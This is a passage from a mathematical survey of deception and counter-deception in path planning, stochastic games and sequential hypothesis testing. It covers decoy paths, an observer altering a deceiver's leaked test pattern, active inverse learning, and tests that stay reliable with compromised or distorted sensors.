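where $s_1$ is the starting state and $W_G(s)$ is higher the more cheaply the agent can reach $G$ from $s$. Suppose that each step closer to a goal multiplies its likelihood by 1.65, and that two goals start out equally likely. An agent that has moved two steps closer to its true goal and five steps closer to a decoy makes the decoy about 4.5 times as likely as the true goal, which gives the decoy a probability of 82%.

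The agent can exaggerate, making a decoy look more likely than the true goal, or be ambiguous, making all the goals look about equally likely. Either way, each state has a penalty that depends on the observer's beliefs there. A linear program computes how often the agent should visit each state and take each action while still reaching its true goal with the highest possible probability. A second program then finds the quickest of the equally deceptive plans. If the observer expects nearly random movement, the agent's movements reveal little about its goal, so the agent takes a shortest path.

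They tested exaggeration on people. In the first study, 320 participants saw part of a path across a 9×9 grid and guessed which of two goals the agent was heading for. Those who saw an exaggerated path guessed wrong ten times as often as those who saw a shortest path, and twice as often as those who saw a path from an earlier method based on local search. A simple heuristic, visiting the decoy first, also worked well. In another study, with four possible goals and 240 participants, the planner did significantly better than the heuristic. The deception worked even though participants weren't using the maximum-entropy formula, so it didn't depend on a perfect model of the observer.

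This approach treats the primary task as a constraint instead of trading it off against deception. In a simulation on the street map of Manhattan, the agent had to arrive by a deadline with a probability of at least 0.8. It took a shortest path when given 30 minutes, but first went towards the decoy when given 40. A deceiver with a deadline may find it easier to specify how late it can arrive than to decide how much weight to give a unit of log-likelihood.

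In *Multi-agent Deception in Attack-Defense Stochastic Game*, Li (2020) simulates the observer's beliefs and its response to them. Several defenders protect targets on a grid from one attacker, the observer, and only the defenders know which target is valuable. The attacker starts with equal probabilities for every possible arrangement of values. After each move by the defenders, it multiplies the probability of each arrangement by the chance that honest defenders would have made that move under that arrangement, then rescales the results to sum to 1. It then chooses its move by mixing the best strategies for each arrangement according to these probabilities.

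The defenders see everything the attacker sees, so they can calculate its beliefs exactly. Before each move, they simulate every sequence of their next $k$ moves, along with the attacker's changing beliefs and likely replies. They score the position at the end of each sequence by its value if both sides knew the truth and played optimally from then on. Then they make the first move of the best sequence and repeat the process. A defender might, for example, give up a good position near the valuable target to look as if it were guarding a worthless one.

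The defenders scored 5 points for catching the attacker and −5 for losing the valuable target. Looking two steps ahead, they averaged 3.3 points, compared with −0.6 for a one-step approximation to a Bayesian Nash equilibrium (a Nash equilibrium for players who are uncertain about facts such as the value of the targets). This doesn't show that deception beats equilibrium play, because the comparison strategy was only approximate and the simulated attacker never considers that the defenders might be trying to mislead it. In a zero-sum game, no strategy can gain more than the equilibrium value against an opponent who plays an exact equilibrium strategy.

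A third step of lookahead improved the score by about 2% and took about 100 times as much computation. To save time, Li also tried searching only a sample of the possible moves. This version averaged 1.2 points against the attacker it had been designed for, but −0.9 against one that used the one-step equilibrium strategy. The full search's score fell by only about 0.15 points when the attacker changed in the same way.

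Both planners face an observer whose method of inference stays the same. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who learns, such as a gang that watches a cash truck over many trips. The observer guesses the destination from the first part of each route, then updates its model after finding out the whole route and the true destination. Planners designed for a fixed observer became much less deceptive over repeated trips. Adjusting the plan after every trip helps, but the planner is then always responding to the observer's previous update. Cao and colleagues instead train the planner's starting strategy over several trips at a time, so that it accounts for how the observer will learn. In their grid simulations, this kept the deception working without making the routes much less efficient.

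Simulating how the observer acts on its beliefs can also show how much deception is worth. Zhou and colleagues have to choose $\lambda$ themselves, because nothing in the deceiver's journey depends on the result of the test. *Deception and Counter Deception in Adversarial Graph Traversal Game* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and Shishika, 2026) doesn't need such a weight. In one example, a traveller crosses a road network while a saboteur makes some of the roads more costly. The saboteur is one of two types, which can damage different roads and have probabilities of 80% and 20%. The traveller doesn't know which type it faces.

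A saboteur of the rarer type could do more damage early, but this would reveal its type and let the traveller choose a better route. In equilibrium, it starts with the same move as the common type and waits until the traveller is committed to a route. It then raises the cost of a later road to 25, whereas the common type would raise it to 10. The journey costs the traveller 17 on average, about 17% more than if the traveller had known the saboteur's type from the start. The traveller knows that the saboteur may be hiding its type, but still takes this route because the other would cost 45.8 on average.

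Until the saboteur strikes, the traveller's beliefs stay at their original 80% and 20%, which are enough to make the traveller take the route that benefits the saboteur. Earlier work had suggested that a deceiver should aim for maximum uncertainty, which here would be 50% each. A fixed reward for increasing the traveller's uncertainty could have led the saboteur to a worse strategy.

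## Counter-deception by changing what the deceiver believes about the test

The deceiver in Zhou and colleagues' model chooses its push based on the pattern it thinks the observer is testing for. If the observer can change that belief, it can change how the vehicle moves without improving its own test.

The agents who leak the deceiver's plans can also replace the pattern $f_c$ with another. To predict a new pattern's effect, the observer must know the differential equations that turn a pattern into control coefficients. The conference paper left these equations out of the leaked information, and Zhou and colleagues added them in the later version.

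The result is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice first and a follower then responds optimally. Here the observer leads by choosing $f_c$. The deceiver believes that $f_c$ is the pattern used in the observer's test and solves its control problem on that assumption. The follower in an ordinary Stackelberg game knows the leader's choice, but the deceiver does not know that the observer has made one.

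Xin, Xu and Hong (2026), in *Deception Equilibrium Analysis for Three-Party Stackelberg Game with Insider*, study a related game in which a defender chooses an action together with a false value for some parameter, such as the quality of a radio channel. An insider and several attackers believe the false value and respond optimally to it, while the defender's payoff depends on the true value. Xin and colleagues also derive a necessary and sufficient condition for the defender to do equally well if the others can't see its action before choosing their own. The insider and attackers never notice the deception, so the only limit on the lie is the set of values the defender may announce. Zhou and colleagues instead penalize the observer for large changes.

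### What the observer tries to minimise

For this part of the model, the target velocity is zero and the pattern has no constant part ($f_d=0$). The observer wants the deceiver to behave more as $H_0$ predicts, so it chooses $f_c$ to make the expected log-likelihood ratio as low as possible. In this case, the previous section's formula for that expectation becomes

$$\mathbb{E}[\log L_T]=\frac{1}{\sigma_W^2}\int_0^T\Big[-\frac{\eta_th_{11}+\rho_th_{02}}{r_\beta}\,f_c+\big(\kappa-\tfrac12\big)h_{02}\,f_c^2\Big]dt.$$

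As before, $\eta_t$ and $\rho_t$ are coefficients of the deceiver's control rules, and $\kappa$ is the relative intensity of misdirection. The new quantities are averages over the random disturbances:

$$h_{20}=\mathbb{E}[V_t^2],\qquad h_{11}=\mathbb{E}[V_tY_t],\qquad h_{02}=\mathbb{E}[Y_t^2].$$

The observer can calculate these moments without simulating a single journey. Applying Itô's formula (the chain rule for noisy paths) to $V_t^2$, $V_tY_t$ and $Y_t^2$, and then averaging, gives

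$$\begin{aligned}
\dot h_{20}&=-\tfrac{2}{r_\alpha}(\mu h_{20}+\eta h_{11})+\sigma_B^2,\\
\dot h_{11}&=\Big(\kappa f_c-\tfrac{\rho}{r_\beta}-\tfrac{\mu}{r_\alpha}\Big)h_{11}+\Big(1-\tfrac{\eta}{r_\beta}\Big)h_{20}-\tfrac{\eta}{r_\alpha}h_{02},\\
\dot h_{02}&=2\Big(1-\tfrac{\eta}{r_\beta}\Big)h_{11}+2\Big(\kappa f_c-\tfrac{\rho}{r_\beta}\Big)h_{02}+\sigma_W^2.
\end{aligned}$$

The observer picks a candidate pattern and solves for $\mu$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ backwards from the end of the journey. It then solves the moment equations forwards from the start and computes the integral.

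At full intensity, $\eta$ and $\rho$ are zero and the vehicle moves exactly as $H_1$ predicts. The statistic is then the KL divergence between the two hypotheses,

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma_W^2}\int_0^Th_{02}\,f_c^2\,dt,$$

and the observer, by minimising it, is trying to make the two hypotheses harder to tell apart.

### Why removing the pattern is a local optimum

If the observer could set $f_c=0$, both hypotheses would predict the same motion and the deceiver would have no reason to push. Zhou and colleagues prove, assuming that the solutions vary smoothly with the pattern, that $f_c=0$ is a local minimiser of the observer's objective whenever $\tfrac12<\kappa\le1$, so no small change to the pattern can lower the statistic.

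The proof perturbs the zero pattern by setting $f_c=\varepsilon u(t)$, where $u$ is any function of time and $\varepsilon$ is small. It then computes the first and second variations, which are the analogues of first and second derivatives when the variable is a function.

1. The source term in the equation for $\rho$ is proportional to $f_c^2$, so $\rho$ is of order $\varepsilon^2$. Since $\eta$ is driven by $\rho$, it is of order $\varepsilon^2$ too.
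2. The first term of the observer's integral multiplies these coefficients by $f_c$, which makes it of order $\varepsilon^3$.
3. In the second term, $h_{02}$ can be replaced by its value on an honest journey, $h_{02}^0$, with an error of order $\varepsilon^3$.

This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}[\log L_T]=\varepsilon^2\,\frac{\kappa-\frac12}{\sigma_W^2}\int_0^Th_{02}^0\,u^2\,dt+O(\varepsilon^3).$$

There is no term in $\varepsilon$, so the first variation is zero. The second variation is twice the coefficient of $\varepsilon^2$. It is positive for every $u$ other than zero if $\kappa>\tfrac12$, because the average squared position is positive. (For functions, a positive second variation doesn't always guarantee a minimum. It does here if the vehicle starts away from position zero, since $h_{02}^0$ then stays above some positive number.)

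### What happens below half intensity

Zhou and colleagues don't discuss lower intensities, but the same formula implies that if $\kappa<\tfrac12$, the second variation is negative in every direction and $f_c=0$ becomes a local maximiser. At exactly $\kappa=\tfrac12$ the second variation vanishes, and the terms of order $\varepsilon^3$ determine the behaviour near $f_c=0$.

Below half intensity, then, an observer that follows its objective will prefer a nonzero pattern. The deceiver performs only about a fraction $\kappa$ of whatever pattern it is given, so when the observer strengthens the pattern, the push that $H_1$ predicts grows faster than the actual push. $H_1$ then fits the record less well, and the statistic falls. But the actual push also grows, so the observer's score improves while the deceiver disturbs the vehicle more, even though the observer wanted less disturbance.

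In the sine-wave experiment on the deceiver's choices, making the deceiver drive honestly would have been worse under the observer's own objective. At $\kappa=0.12$, the expected statistic was about −70. If the observer's agents had deleted the pattern, the deceiver would have driven honestly, at a quarter of the primary cost, and the statistic would have been zero, a loss of about 70 for the observer.

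A statistic near zero and a strongly negative one mean different things. A value of −70 is overwhelming evidence for $H_0$ over an alternative that predicts something else. A value near zero means that the data barely distinguish the hypotheses. If this is because $f_c$ has been set to zero, the two hypotheses are identical, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every possible journey and a sequential test never reaches either threshold.

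Zhou and colleagues write that an observer who confirms $H_0$ can conclude that the deceiver is not perturbing the position. But in the case their theorem covers, the best nearby outcome is a test that can't confirm anything. The observer would still have good reason to think the vehicle honest, because its own agents had removed the pattern. An objective that measured the push directly, such as $\int_0^T\mathbb{E}[\beta_t^2]\,dt$, would avoid the problem because it is lowest at $f_c=0$ for every intensity.

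The theorem's result is also only local. At full intensity the statistic is a KL divergence and can't be negative, so zero is the best pattern overall. At any lower intensity, the observer can in principle do better with a very strong pattern. Suppose $f_c$ is a large positive constant, which predicts a push away from position zero in proportion to the distance from it. Following this pattern takes a lot of control effort, so a deceiver with $\kappa<1$ does better by moving quickly towards zero, where the pattern predicts no push. This movement, opposite to the predicted push, is strong evidence against $H_1$. Leaving out velocity and noise, the deceiver's equations imply that at $\kappa=0.89$ the statistic turns negative once $f_cT$ exceeds about 2.9, and that it keeps falling as $f_c$ grows. Again, the observer would get its low score from a vehicle behaving very oddly.

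### Penalties for suspicious changes

A deceiver that wants to mislead would hardly accept a pattern that contains no misdirection. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a penalty for moving away from the pattern that the deceiver started with, $f_c^{\text{initial}}$. The observer now minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[\log L_T]+\frac{\lambda_{\text{reg}}}{\sigma_W^2}\,\mathcal P(f_c),$$

where $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ sets how sceptical the deceiver is. They try two forms of the penalty:

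$$\mathcal P=\int_0^T\big(f_c-f_c^{\text{initial}}\big)^2dt\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathcal P=-\int_0^Tf_c^{\text{initial}}\log\frac{f_c}{f_c^{\text{initial}}}\,dt.$$

The quadratic penalty is the same for increases and decreases of equal size and stays finite at $f_c=0$. The logarithmic penalty requires a positive pattern and grows without bound as $f_c$ approaches zero, so the observer can never remove the pattern completely.

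Zhou and colleagues describe the second form as inspired by the KL divergence. Unlike a divergence, it keeps falling as $f_c$ rises above the initial pattern, instead of reaching its minimum where the two patterns agree, so it favors exaggerated patterns. This does no harm at full intensity, where a stronger pattern always raises the statistic. At lower intensities, this form would not stop the observer from choosing an enormous pattern.

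A modeller could also set a hard limit on the change, as Gould and Vamvoudakis (2025) do in *A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* for a game given by a table of payoffs. One player knows the true table and shows the victim an altered one. The alterations for each of the victim's actions may total at most a budget $\Delta$. Both players know $\Delta$, which is meant to keep the altered table plausible.

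They then compare a victim who believes the altered table with one who prepares for the worst alteration the budget allows, and prove that both choose the same strategies. Whatever strategy the wary victim chooses, the other player could play a single action for which it has overstated the victim's payoff by the full $\Delta$. This possibility lowers the guaranteed payoff of every strategy by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. Knowing that deception is possible therefore doesn't by itself help the victim resist it.

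The result depends on the game being zero-sum and on the victim having no information except the altered table. The deceiver in the vehicle model is in a better position because it knows its previous pattern and could return to it if it became suspicious.

### Three ways to find the best pattern

With a penalty, the observer's problem generally has no closed-form solution. Zhou and colleagues solve it numerically in three ways, each dividing the journey into 200 equal steps. The formulas below use the initial pattern from their main experiment, $f_c^{\text{initial}}=1$.

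Fixed-point iteration alternates between calculating the moments and choosing the pattern:

1. Start with a guess for $f_c$ at each of the 201 grid points.
2. Solve for $\mu$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ backwards and for the moments forwards. (They use an explicit Runge–Kutta method of order 8.)
3. Hold all these quantities fixed and minimise the integrand separately at each time. With the quadratic penalty, the new pattern is

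$$f_c=\frac{2\lambda_{\text{reg}}+(\eta h_{11}+\rho h_{02})/r_\beta}{2\lambda_{\text{reg}}+(2\kappa-1)h_{02}}.$$

4. Repeat until the Euclidean norm of the change in $f_c$, taken over all grid points, is below $10^{-3}$.

With the logarithmic penalty, the third step requires the positive root of a quadratic equation. At full intensity this is just $f_c=\sqrt{\lambda_{\text{reg}}/h_{02}}$.

The quadratic update works only if its denominator is positive. Below half intensity, this requires $\lambda_{\text{reg}}>(\tfrac12-\kappa)h_{02}$; otherwise the formula returns a maximum instead of a minimum. The third step holds the moments fixed, so it does not account for how a stronger pattern early in the journey changes the vehicle's later positions. The method therefore converges to a point slightly off the true optimum. The difference is small on a short journey because the position has little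 time to change.

The second method represents $f_c$ with a neural network that maps time to the pattern's value. The network has four layers, with 32 neurons in each hidden layer and hyperbolic tangent activations. For the logarithmic penalty, an exponential function at the output keeps the pattern positive. In each of 500 training epochs, the program solves both systems of equations with simple Euler steps, computes the observer's objective, and uses it as the loss for the Adam optimiser, with an initial learning rate of 0.001. Because the program differentiates through the whole calculation, this method does account for how the pattern affects later positions.

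The forward-backward sweep treats $f_c$ as the control of a deterministic system whose state consists of $\mu$, $\eta$, $\rho$ and the three moments. Call these six quantities $x_i$. Each gets a costate $\psi_i$, which measures how much a small change in $x_i$ would affect the objective. If $\ell$ is the integrand of the objective multiplied by $\sigma_W^2$, the method uses the Hamiltonian

$$H=\ell+\sum_{i=1}^6\psi_i\dot x_i,\qquad\dot\psi_i=-\frac{\partial H}{\partial x_i}.$$

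Each pass solves the state equations with the current pattern, then the costate equations, and then replaces $f_c$ at every time with the value that minimises $H$. The stopping rule is the same as for the fixed-point iteration. At full intensity with the quadratic penalty, the update is

$$f_c=\frac{2\lambda_{\text{reg}}-\psi_{11}h_{11}-2\psi_{02}h_{02}}{2\lambda_{\text{reg}}+h_{02}},$$

where $\psi_{11}$ and $\psi_{02}$ are the costates of $h_{11}$ and $h_{02}$. Without the costates, this would be the fixed-point update, so they supply the correction for later positions.

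Zhou and colleagues set all six costates to zero at time $T$. This is right for the moments, whose starting values are given. But $\mu$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ have given values at time $T$ and are free at time 0, so their costates should be zero at time 0 instead. The error has no effect at full intensity, because these three costates then drop out of the update, but it could affect a sweep at lower intensity.

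### How far the statistic falls

In the main experiment, the journey starts at position 2 with velocity 1 and lasts 0.1 time units. Both noise levels are 0.1, $r_\beta$ is 10, and the other three weights are 1. Zhou and colleagues report an expected statistic of 23.21 under the original pattern, $f_c=1$.

Their list of parameters omits the misdirection intensity $\lambda$, but the reported value reveals it. Suppose that $\lambda=0.1$, which is the largest permitted value, $r_\beta\sigma_W^2$. Then $\kappa=1$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ are zero, and the equation for $\mu$ becomes $\dot\mu=\mu^2-1$ with $\mu_T=1$, so $\mu$ is 1 throughout. The moment equations reduce to

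$$\dot h_{20}=-2h_{20}+0.01,\qquad\dot h_{11}=h_{20},\qquad\dot h_{02}=2h_{11}+2h_{02}+0.01,$$

with starting values 1, 2 and 4. The average squared position $h_{02}$ rises from 4 to about 5.34, and its integral over the journey is 0.4646. Multiplying by $1/(2\sigma_W^2)=50$ gives 23.23. If the integral is replaced by a sum over 200 steps that uses the value at the start of each step, the result is 23.21, exactly as reported.

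The table shows what the observer achieves by changing the pattern. The second column comes from the fixed-point formulas. The last column estimates how often the envisioned observer, testing for the new pattern with 5% error rates, would accept $H_1$ before the journey ends.

| Penalty and weight $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ | $f_c$ at the start | $\mathbb{E}[\log L_T]$ | Chance of accepting $H_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
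| Original pattern | 1 | 23.21 | 95% |
| Logarithmic, 1.0 | 0.50 | 5.00 | about 85% |
| Quadratic, 1.0 | 0.33 | 2.17 | about 50% |
| Logarithmic, 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.50 | about 1% |
| Quadratic, 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | almost none |

The three solvers gave largely consistent patterns. At full intensity, the fixed-point formula for the logarithmic penalty sets $h_{02}f_c^2$ equal to $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ at all times, so the statistic must be $5\lambda_{\text{reg}}$, which matches both reported values. Accounting for the effect on later positions would lower the 5.00 to about 4.9.

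A weaker penalty lets the observer remove more of the pattern. With the quadratic penalty and a weight of 0.1, the deceiver's initial push drops from 2 to about 0.1. The observer makes the deceiver's behaviour nearly ordinary by making the alternative nearly ordinary too. The envisioned test almost always ends undecided, since its sum typically stays within about 0.3 of zero and the thresholds are at $\pm2.94$. None of these sums is negative, so none is evidence for $H_0$.

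It is less clear what the observer learns from changing the pattern. At full intensity, an observer who knows the pattern can already subtract the push from the record, as the previous section explained, so the leak alone is enough to find out what the vehicle is doing. Changing the pattern would still be useful if the observer wanted to keep the vehicle on course or help other observers who had no access to the leak.

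### Repeated changes

The observer can overcome a deceiver's scepticism by changing the pattern gradually. Zhou and colleagues simulate several rounds. In each round, the deceiver uses the pattern from the previous round, and the observer then computes a new one with a quadratic penalty on its distance from the current pattern.

The first pattern is $f_c(t)=20(0.03-t)$, which falls from 0.6 to −1.4 over the journey. The noise levels are 0.15, $r_\alpha$ is 2, $\lambda$ is 0.2 and $\lambda_{\text{reg}}$ is 1.5. These values give $\kappa=0.89$, which is above one half, so the theorem applies and the observer has reason to move towards zero. After two rounds, the statistic and the primary cost were close to those of an honest journey, and the vehicle's path and controls had also moved towards the honest ones.

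The fixed-point formula explains why this is so quick. The average squared position is about 4, and the terms with $\eta$ and $\rho$ are small, so each round multiplies the pattern by roughly

$$\frac{2\lambda_{\text{reg}}}{2\lambda_{\text{reg}}+(2\kappa-1)h_{02}}\approx\frac{3}{3+0.78\times4}\approx0.49.$$

Halving the pattern cuts the statistic to about a quarter, because the statistic depends on $f_c^2$. By this estimate, two changes bring it down from about 3.5 to 0.2. The primary cost falls from about 1.3 to under 0.6, compared with 0.53 for an honest journey.

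Gradual change is effective because the penalty in each round is measured from the previous round's pattern. Two changes that each halve the pattern remove three quarters of it, but the deceiver in the model never compares the latest pattern with the first. If the penalty were always measured from the original pattern, the observer would reach its best compromise in the first round and have no reason to go further. Zhou and colleagues caution that the pattern keeps shrinking only if the deceiver accepts every change the observer makes, and they leave modeling this acceptance to future work.

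### Active inverse learning: making hypotheses easier to tell apart

A leader can also use its first move to make the follower's behaviour more informative. Ward, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games*, study a leader, such as a driving assistant, that tries to infer which of a few possible objectives a human follower has. The follower tries to track a path derived from the leader's while limiting its control effort, and it makes some random errors. The leader chooses its path so that followers with different objectives would respond as differently as possible.

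Under hypothesis $i$, the follower's state at time $t$ is normally distributed with mean $\xi_t^i$ and covariance matrix $\Lambda_t^i$. The leader can influence only the means. Ward and colleagues measure how far apart two hypotheses are by

$$D_{ij}=\sum_{t=1}^{\tau}(\xi_t^i-\xi_t^j)^\top\big[(\Lambda_t^i)^{-1}+(\Lambda_t^j)^{-1}\big](\xi_t^i-\xi_t^j),$$

where $\tau$ is the number of steps in the plan. Up to a constant factor, each term is the part of the KL divergence, added up in both directions, that the leader can change. The leader maximises the smallest $D_{ij}$ over all pairs, so that no two hypotheses remain hard to separate.

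Since each $D_{ij}$ is a convex function of the leader's inputs, maximising the smallest one isn't a convex problem. But it can be written as minimising the difference of two convex functions. The convex-concave procedure replaces the subtracted function with a linear approximation at the current solution, solves the resulting convex problem, and repeats. It usually finds a good local solution, but not necessarily the best one.

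They tested the method in two games with three hypotheses each. In the first, a rover pursues one of three rovers controlled by the leader, and the leader has to work out which one. The optimised paths sent the leader's three rovers in different directions. In the second, a driver follows a suggested path at the suggested speed, more slowly, or faster. The leader started with a probability of one third for each hypothesis and updated these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each step.

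Over 100 simulations, the error in these probabilities shrank faster with optimised paths than with random ones. In the pursuit game, the error was orders of magnitude smaller. In the driving game, the benefit became significant only after about six seconds, because the edges of the road left the leader less freedom to provoke distinctive responses.

Ward and colleagues' leader thus tries to increase the KL divergence by making hypotheses about the follower's objective produce different behaviour, so that a test can choose between them quickly. At full intensity, the observer of the vehicle instead tries to decrease the divergence by making the hypotheses about misdirection merge, to reduce misdirection. An observer could in principle combine the two aims by first reducing the misdirection and then provoking movements that reveal the driver's destination, but Zhou and colleagues' model has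 no hypotheses about the primary task to test.

*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) extends active learning to objectives with unknown continuous parameters. The worse an action is for the follower, the less often the follower chooses it, but every action has some chance of being chosen. The leader repeatedly picks the action with the greatest Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of the follower's responses changes with the parameters, and then updates its estimate by maximum likelihood. Fisher information determines the KL divergence between the responses for two nearby parameter values, so the leader chooses actions in much the same way as Ward and colleagues' leader does with a short list of hypotheses.

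Chen and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true parameters. But informative actions may have a high cost for the leader, so in a second version the leader minimises its expected cost minus a weight times the information gained. The weight shrinks to zero over time, so the leader explores early and later acts on what it has learned. If the costs are quadratic, its strategy approaches the one it would choose if it knew the follower's costs from the start.

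The proof requires that different parameter values produce different responses, whichever action the leader takes. It also requires the follower to respond to each action according to the follower's true costs, without regard to what the leader will learn. A driver who knew that the assistant was classifying drivers could violate the second condition by imitating another type of driver until the classification ended. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores deceptive followers.

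## Counter-deception by designing a test that survives corrupted evidence

An observer who can't change what the deceiver believes can still choose a test that limits the damage from false evidence. The best design depends on what the deceiver can corrupt, and guarding against corruption can slow the test even when nobody is cheating.

### Voting among sensors

Suppose seven cameras watch the truck and the driver's friends have taken over two of them. The observer knows how many cameras they control, but not which ones. Engineers call such sensors Byzantine, which means they may report anything. The observer can't rely on the sum of the log-likelihood ratios from all seven cameras, because one false reading could be extreme enough to outweigh all the others.

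Li and colleagues replace the sum with a vote among $s$ sensors, each of which delivers one reading per time step. An attacker controls $c$ of the sensors, and these stay the same throughout the test.

1. The observer keeps a separate log-likelihood ratio for each sensor.
2. It notes when each of these sums first reaches an upper threshold $b$, and when it first reaches a lower threshold $-b$.
3. Once $s-c$ sensors have crossed the same threshold, the observer stops and accepts the corresponding hypothesis.

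With seven cameras, two of them compromised, a decision requires five votes. The five honest cameras can cast all five votes themselves, so the attacker can't block the right decision forever. A wrong decision requires three honest cameras to err along with the two compromised ones.

Li and colleagues judge a test by its rate, $\log(1/\alpha)$ divided by the average number of time steps, when both error probabilities equal a very small $\alpha$. An honest sensor ever crosses the wrong threshold with a probability of about $e^{-b}$. A wrong decision requires $s-2c$ honest sensors to do so, which has a probability of about $e^{-(s-2c)b}$ if we ignore constant factors. Crossing the right threshold takes about $b/I$ steps, where $I$ is the smaller of the two KL divergences for a single sensor. The rate is therefore

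$$\frac{(s-2c)\,b}{b/I}=(s-2c)\,I.$$

No other test can guarantee a better rate, because the attacker can make its sensors report as if the other hypothesis were true. Suppose there are seven cameras, and the attacker controls cameras 1 and 2 if $H_0$ is true, but cameras 6 and 7 if $H_1$ is true. Under both hypotheses, cameras 1 and 2 then produce readings typical of $H_1$, and cameras 6 and 7 produce readings typical of $H_0$. Only the three middle cameras help the observer tell the hypotheses apart. The voting rule and this attack form a Nash equilibrium. Each additional compromised sensor removes two sensors' worth of evidence, so an attacker who controls half of the sensors leaves the observer with none.

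In the running example, $I=0.125$. With an error rate of 0.001, $\log(1/\alpha)$ is 6.9, so the test under attack takes about $6.9/(3\times0.125)$, or 18 time steps. An observer who could trust all seven cameras would add up their evidence and finish in about 8. If the observer uses the voting rule and nobody attacks, Li and colleagues guarantee a rate of only $(s-c)I$, which gives about 11 steps, three more than if the observer could trust every camera.

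These figures hold in the limit as the error rate approaches zero, and 0.001 is not very close to that limit when the signal is this weak. There are ten ways to choose three honest cameras out of five, so the threshold has to be about 3.1 instead of 2.3. The observer must also wait for the slowest of the five honest cameras, which takes about twice as long as an average one. Treating each sum as a continuous path gives an average of about 50 steps under attack. Li and colleagues' simulations confirm the limit, but they use ten sensors with a much stronger signal ($I=2$) and thresholds of up to 100,000, so they give little information about tests with ordinary error rates.

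The sequential design still has a clear advantage in the limit. Li and colleagues compare it with an earlier fixed-size test whose rate is $(s-2c)\tilde I$, where $\tilde I$ is always smaller than $I$. For normal readings with equal variances, $\tilde I$ is a quarter of $I$, so the fixed-size test would need about 74 steps instead of 18. Voting also requires little communication, since a sensor can compute its own sum and report only when that sum crosses a threshold.

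An observer who doesn't know $c$ can plan for some maximum $\bar c$ and require $s-\bar c$ votes. The guaranteed rate is then $(s-\bar c-c)I$. If the driver's friends control one camera and the observer has planned for two, the limiting formula gives 14 steps, compared with 11 if the observer had planned for one. Planning for too few compromised cameras is more dangerous. If five votes are required and three cameras are compromised, the attacker can withhold the fifth vote for the truth indefinitely, and can cause a wrong decision if just two honest cameras err.

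Li and colleagues assume that all the sensors are equally good and that their readings are independent. In *Secure Detection*, Ren and Mo drop the equal-quality assumption and ask which sensors to deploy within a budget for the best detection under attack. The independence assumption matters more for the truck, because a traffic jam shifts the readings of all seven cameras together. Three uncompromised cameras may then cross the wrong threshold for the same reason, with a probability that can be much higher than $e^{-3b}$.

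### Small distortions of every reading

Voting doesn't help if the deceiver can distort every reading. The observer can still test reliably if it knows how large the distortion can be. Pan and colleagues model this case as a game in which an adversary tries to prolong a test of $M$ hypotheses.

Under hypothesis $H_i$, the genuine readings have a distribution $P_i$ over a finite set of values. The adversary replaces each value at random, using a fixed table of probabilities, and so produces a new distribution within a distance $\Delta$ of $P_i$. Write $\mathcal Q_i$ for the set of all distributions that it could produce this way. The observer knows $\Delta$, and so it knows each $\mathcal Q_i$, but not which member the adversary has chosen. It must keep every error probability below $\alpha$ whatever the adversary does. Its payoff is

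$$\sum_{i=1}^{M}w_i\,\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{\mathbb E_i[T]},$$

where $T$ is the number of readings and the positive weights $w_i$ express how much the observer cares about speed under each hypothesis. The adversary tries to make this payoff as small as possible.

The observer's equilibrium strategy is a sequential version of Hoeffding's test. After $n$ readings with observed frequencies $\hat q$, it calculates how far the data are from each hypothesis:

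$$d_j=\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q_j}D(\hat q\,\|\,Q).$$

The test stops when $d_j$ is above a threshold $\gamma_n$ for every hypothesis except one, and accepts that one. The threshold is $\log(1/\alpha)/n$ plus terms that allow for random variation in the frequencies.

The adversary makes the true hypothesis look as much as possible like its nearest rival. Under $H_i$, it picks the member of $\mathcal Q_i$ with the smallest divergence from any distribution it could have produced under another hypothesis. Pan and colleagues proved that neither side can then improve its payoff in the limit as $\alpha$ approaches zero. In that limit, the payoff is the weighted sum of these smallest divergences. The strategies don't depend on the weights, so the adversary gains nothing by finding out which hypotheses the observer cares about most.

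The theorem requires the set of permitted distortions to be compact (closed and bounded), which ensures that a closest distribution exists. The limit $\Delta$ must also be small enough to keep the sets $\mathcal Q_i$ from overlapping. If two of them overlapped, the adversary could make their hypotheses look identical to any test.

In the first simulation, a coin lands heads 38% of the time under one hypothesis and 50% under the other. The adversary may move either probability by 2.5 percentage points. Its best choice is to move them towards each other, to 40.5% and 47.5%. This cuts the divergence from about 0.03 per flip to about 0.01, which makes the test roughly three times as long. Pan and colleagues ran the test 50,000 times at each of several error rates, and the test's rate approached the predicted value as the error rate fell.

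They also used images of handwritten digits, with every pixel turned either black or white. White pixels make up 9.4% of an average image of a 1 and 15.2% of an average image of a 4. The adversary's best distortion changed these figures to about 10.5% and 13.9%, and the test's rate again approached its theoretical limit. The test uses only the proportion of white pixels, so it isn't a practical way to recognise digits.

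Robust hypothesis testing, an older approach, also surrounds each hypothesis with a set of possible distributions. It looks for the distributions, one from each set, that are hardest to tell apart, and uses the best test for these "least favourable" distributions. For the coin, that is Wald's test of 40.5% against 47.5%. Pan and colleagues point out that robust sequential tests usually minimise the longest expected duration for fixed error limits, whereas their observer maximises a weighted sum of rates as the errors vanish. With more than two hypotheses, the least favourable distributions in a robust sequential test can also depend on earlier readings, while Pan and colleagues' adversary distorts every reading in the same way.

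For the coin, the robust test is much faster than Pan and colleagues' test at ordinary error rates. With an error rate of 0.1%, Wald's test of 40.5% against 47.5% takes about 700 flips in the worst case. Pan and colleagues' threshold implies roughly 3,500 flips at the same error rate, because it includes allowances that are negligible only for very long tests. The robust test also still works against an adversary who changes the distortion from one flip to the next, provided the chance of heads always stays within the limit. Pan and colleagues' test is more useful when there are several hypotheses and no single pair of distributions represents the worst case.

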